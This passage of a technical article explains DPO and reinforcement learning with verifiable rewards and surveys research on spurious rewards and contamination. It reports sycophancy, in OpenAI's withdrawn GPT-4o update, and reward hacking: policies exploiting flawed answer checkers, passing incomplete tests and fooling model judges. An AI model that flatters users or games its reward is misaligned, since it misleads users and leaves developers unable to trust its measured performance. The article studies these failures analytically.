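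OpenAI's expert testers were less positive. Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, though none explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

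By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In training, it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to steer models explicitly away from sycophancy.

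Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither includes the data behind its explanation. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed compared with the other changes. There is better evidence that the A/B test failed, since OpenAI reports that its results were favourable and that the company withdrew the model within days.

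Long-term satisfaction may be a better target than immediate approval, but it takes longer to measure and still relies on users noticing when an answer has misled them. Direct tests of a model's behaviour don't rely on users in this way. BullshitBench, for example, checks whether a model challenges a question that makes no sense or answers it confidently. In March 2026, Arena reported that rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models.

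## Training without a learned reward model

Many of the failures described so far depend on a learned reward model, which can reproduce annotators' habits and score unfamiliar answers incorrectly. Two widely used methods don't use one. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with a program that checks them against an answer key or runs tests. Each method removes one reason scores can diverge, but others remain.

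### The implicit reward in DPO

DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective given earlier. With a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

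Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

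The policy's implicit reward for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if less probable. DPO therefore fits a reward model, which is the policy itself. Training requires only the preference pairs and a frozen copy of the starting policy.

Suppose that with $\beta = 0.1$, training makes the Rayleigh answer about the sky twice as probable and the vague answer half as probable. Their implicit rewards are then 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. To reach the gap of 1.5 from the first reward-model example, the ratio of the two probabilities would have to grow by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making each token of a 50-token answer 35% more probable would be enough.

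DPO does not solve the problems of data and evaluation, and Lambert and Calandra thought it added another by merging the reward with the policy, which makes it harder to study either one separately. They expected an implicit reward to be as usable as a learned one in principle, but thought researchers would have to test this.

### Why a falling loss can leave rankings wrong

The DPO loss depends on how far the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has moved from its starting value. Training can therefore lower the loss on a pair while the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. The policy's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which it gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

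Suppose the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to write the vague sky answer as the Rayleigh one, and training improves that ratio a hundredfold. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, and the loss has fallen to 0.49. But the policy is still ten times as likely to write the vague answer. If the starting model favours the rejected answer by a log ratio of $\rho$, the policy's ranking changes only when the loss on that pair falls below

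$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}\right)$$

This threshold is 0.41 for the ratio of 1,000. For two long answers with a log ratio of 40, it is 0.018, which training may never reach.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that starting models often rank two answers wrongly and that DPO rarely reverses their rankings. For many leading models, ranking accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below what a perfect solution to the training objective would achieve.

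Even the exact solution to the training objective can have a ranking accuracy below 100%. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer, that solution at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the answer's odds against the other answer by 58, as in the example about the capital of France. If the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 against the preferred answer, the solution still ranks the other answer higher. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point, therefore causes some wrong rankings.

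A chat model can also be good despite low ranking accuracy. A long answer usually has a lower probability than a short one because it has more tokens, and the policy may seldom write either answer in a pair. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the DPO version of Tulu did almost as well as the best PPO run. The ranking results are better evidence of what DPO fails to learn from its pairs than of how good the resulting chat model is.

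### Answers that the pairs do not cover

Because the DPO loss depends only on a difference, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable. If the Rayleigh answer becomes half as probable and the vague one a hundredth as probable, the loss drops to 0.52. If the Rayleigh answer instead doubles in probability and the vague one stays the same, the loss drops only to 0.66.

When DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a preference pair, the lost probability must go to other answers, and the pair contains no information about their quality. PPO would sample some of those answers and score them with the reward model. Standard DPO never samples from the policy, so it gets no feedback on them.

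This leaves room for overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods overoptimised consistently across different KL budgets, much as policies trained against separate reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Unlike DPO's loss, those of IPO and SLiC don't favour an ever wider gap between the two answers, so limiting the gap evidently isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation. The researchers lacked the compute to test larger models.

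Implicit reward models also generalise worse than explicit ones, even though the two can share the same data, loss and language model. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of an answer, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens, and that the difference is greatest on unfamiliar data.

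This could happen with a paraphrase. DPO may raise the probability of the words "Rayleigh scattering" after the sky prompt. An answer that correctly describes air molecules deflecting short wavelengths uses other words, so its implicit reward may hardly rise. An explicit reward model can score that answer highly if it represents the two answers similarly. The finding partly answers Lambert and Calandra's open question. A team that uses DPO doesn't have to train a separate reward model, but the implicit one in its policy may be worse than a separate one would have been.

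### Rewards from an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the policy's response. For a maths problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it runs the policy's code against unit tests. A policy-gradient method, usually GRPO, then trains the policy on these rewards.

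On GSM8K-style problems, the average reward is the policy's accuracy on the training questions, and the benchmark score is its accuracy on different questions, often computed with a similar program. The two measure nearly the same thing, unlike a preference reward and a GSM8K score, though they can still diverge if the test questions are harder or the scoring rules differ.

DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train R1, the reasoning model that popularised the method in 2025, because the company considered them harder to exploit than learned rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call that reasoning sound in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. A long reinforcement-learning run gives a policy many chances to find answers that a learned reward model overrates, whereas a correct answer key has no comparable errors to find.

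A reward based on the final answer does not depend on the working, so a policy that reaches the right number through two cancelling mistakes receives full credit. The reward can also rise because the scoring program can extract more of the policy's answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's gain on subjects outside its training data comes from answer format. It describes a scoring script for Qwen2.5-Math that, on multiple-choice questions, searches the text for a letter from A to E if the usual extraction does not produce one. A model that puts its letter in an unusual place can pass with this script and fail with a simpler one.

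### Errors in answer checkers and tests

Rule-based checkers mostly make mistakes by rejecting correct answers. For example, a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept just 35 to 58% of correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that had been rewritten but were mathematically identical to the key.

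Unit tests more often make the opposite mistake of accepting a wrong program, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tested. In one study, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Writing more tests doesn't reliably fix this, because 61.9% of the additional tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

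If errors are random, their effect on training is fairly easy to calculate. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The expected reward of a correct answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With a correct checker, $J$ is 1. If both error rates are 20%, $J$ is 0.6, which is the same shrinkage by $1-2e$ that random label errors caused in reward-model accuracy. The theory predicts slower learning when $J$ is between 0 and 1, no useful learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Experiments on code generation broadly match these predictions, although accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones at the same $J$.

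Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues changed a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. The table compares their results with those of two other studies.

| Error in the checker | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Rewards flipped on 40% of questions, chosen at random | 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors |
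| Accepts wrong answers containing "python" | 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker |
| Accepts wrong answers opening with "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Incomplete tests for short programs | Training reward 8.4 points higher, held-out accuracy almost unchanged |

The first checker had the highest error rate of the controlled examples but did little lasting harm, because the policy could not learn which questions had flipped rewards. The "python" checker might have looked almost perfect before training, when few wrong answers contained the word. Measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of answers would then have missed the flaw, just as a reward model's accuracy on old preference pairs is weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers that a trained policy will write.

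Training with a more accurate checker doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy either. Gupta and Joshi describe xVerify, a language model that recognises correct answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker. Using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

### Partial credit

Even with a correct checker, a team must decide how much to reward an answer that is only partly right. Shang and colleagues compared two rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They added two formatting instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, to UltraFeedback prompts. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

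When the model followed one instruction much more often than the other before training, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model initially followed both about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

An example with invented numbers shows how a policy can learn to follow only the easier instruction. Suppose it follows the easier instruction 60% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time, independently, so 1.2% of answers follow both. Under partial credit, the average reward is 0.31. Answers that follow only the easier instruction score 0.19 above the average and make up 58.8% of answers. Fully correct answers score 0.69 above the average but are so rare that, in the simplified model used earlier, their logit rises only about a thirteenth as fast as that of answers following only the easier instruction.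 The policy may therefore get stuck giving half-correct answers, as Shang and colleagues' theorem predicts.

The all-or-nothing reward reinforces only fully correct answers and scores half-correct ones below the average. But only 9% of groups of eight answers contain a fully correct one, and the other groups provide no training signal for GRPO. This may be why the researchers also found cases in which partial credit quickly taught both instructions while the all-or-nothing reward failed. A team would have to measure how often its own policy follows each instruction before choosing between the two rewards.

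### Requests without an answer key

Gains from verifiable rewards don't always extend to open-ended chat. In the stage-by-stage results above, reinforcement learning raised OLMo 3 7B Instruct's MATH score but slightly lowered its AlpacaEval score, while Apertus 70B improved on both.

To extend reinforcement learning to open-ended requests, teams usually have to go back to using a language model as the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning first. When the judges reasoned first, the policies produced answers that fooled even the stronger judge used to measure quality. Through this exploitation, they won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.

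Another approach replaces the answer key with a majority vote, sampling many answers to a question from the policy and rewarding those that match the most common one. This can help on small sets of questions, but in one longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. The policy's samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Overoptimisation against a learned reward model produces the same pattern.

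### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately replaced the correct verifiable reward with poor substitutes while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| Which answers received a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
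| Those matching the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Those matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Those with any content in a box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones, even though a random reward carries no information about mathematics. The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and the two OLMo models improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers.

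Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to an existing behavior of the Qwen model. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code to help solve the problem, although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9% of problems when it did this and 28.0% when it reasoned only in words. Training with every substitute reward made the behavior more common, and with the random reward it eventually appeared in 95.6% of answers. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence saying that it would use Python raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

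Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' tendency to strengthen some habits over others to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the random updates should cancel out, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its ceiling at 0.024. Beyond that, clipping discards updates that would raise the probability further but keeps those that lower it. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach. On average, even random updates therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, training no longer produced reliable gains, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

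The starting score also depended on the prompt. The same team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, again without training. Some of the apparent learning may therefore have been recovery from an unfavourable prompt.

### The dispute over memorised questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, despite seeing only part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the rest in 3.8% of cases and answered correctly in 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model reproduced the missing text for none of the problems.

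Combining their completion rates with the gains that Shao and colleagues measured gives some support to this explanation:

| Benchmark | Problems completed from the first 60% | Gain from random reward, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | at most 4.5 |

The gain is smaller where there is less evidence of memorisation. But the AIME problems are also harder than those in MATH-500, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the table can't show whether the difference comes from contamination, difficulty or chance.

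For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the new problems are long calculations with decimals and differ from MATH-500 problems in more than novelty. For example, planning a solution in code might help with a word problem but do little for a calculation that is already written out.

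In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, though clipping does make the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they say contamination alone can't explain. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, so the Llama result is the stronger evidence against the contamination explanation. But most of their tests still use MATH-500. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

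More recent evidence extends beyond Qwen's maths models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a maths instruction accompanied the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. According to the paper, an instruction can prompt useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates then reinforce it. The model can't have learned any mathematics from the training inputs, because they contained no real problems.

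Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are partly compatible. A model may have learned both the test problems and the habit of solving them in code from the same pretraining data, and random updates could make either easier for the model to use. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in ability.

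This uncertainty also affects the evidence on checker errors. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. They include the experiment in which training still worked with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which used Qwen2.5-7B. That model can complete 21.2% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions. Random errors may be more harmful than the Qwen results suggest.

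A benchmark gain therefore doesn't prove that the reward was right. A team that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong labels and saw its score rise by 24 points could easily have concluded that the labels were good. Gupta and Joshi recommend repeating such experiments with a random reward and with one that checks only the format, on more than one model family, and testing on benchmarks published after the models. Judging by the comparison with a random reward, about eight points of the 29-point gain in Shao and colleagues' experiment depended on rewarding correct answers.
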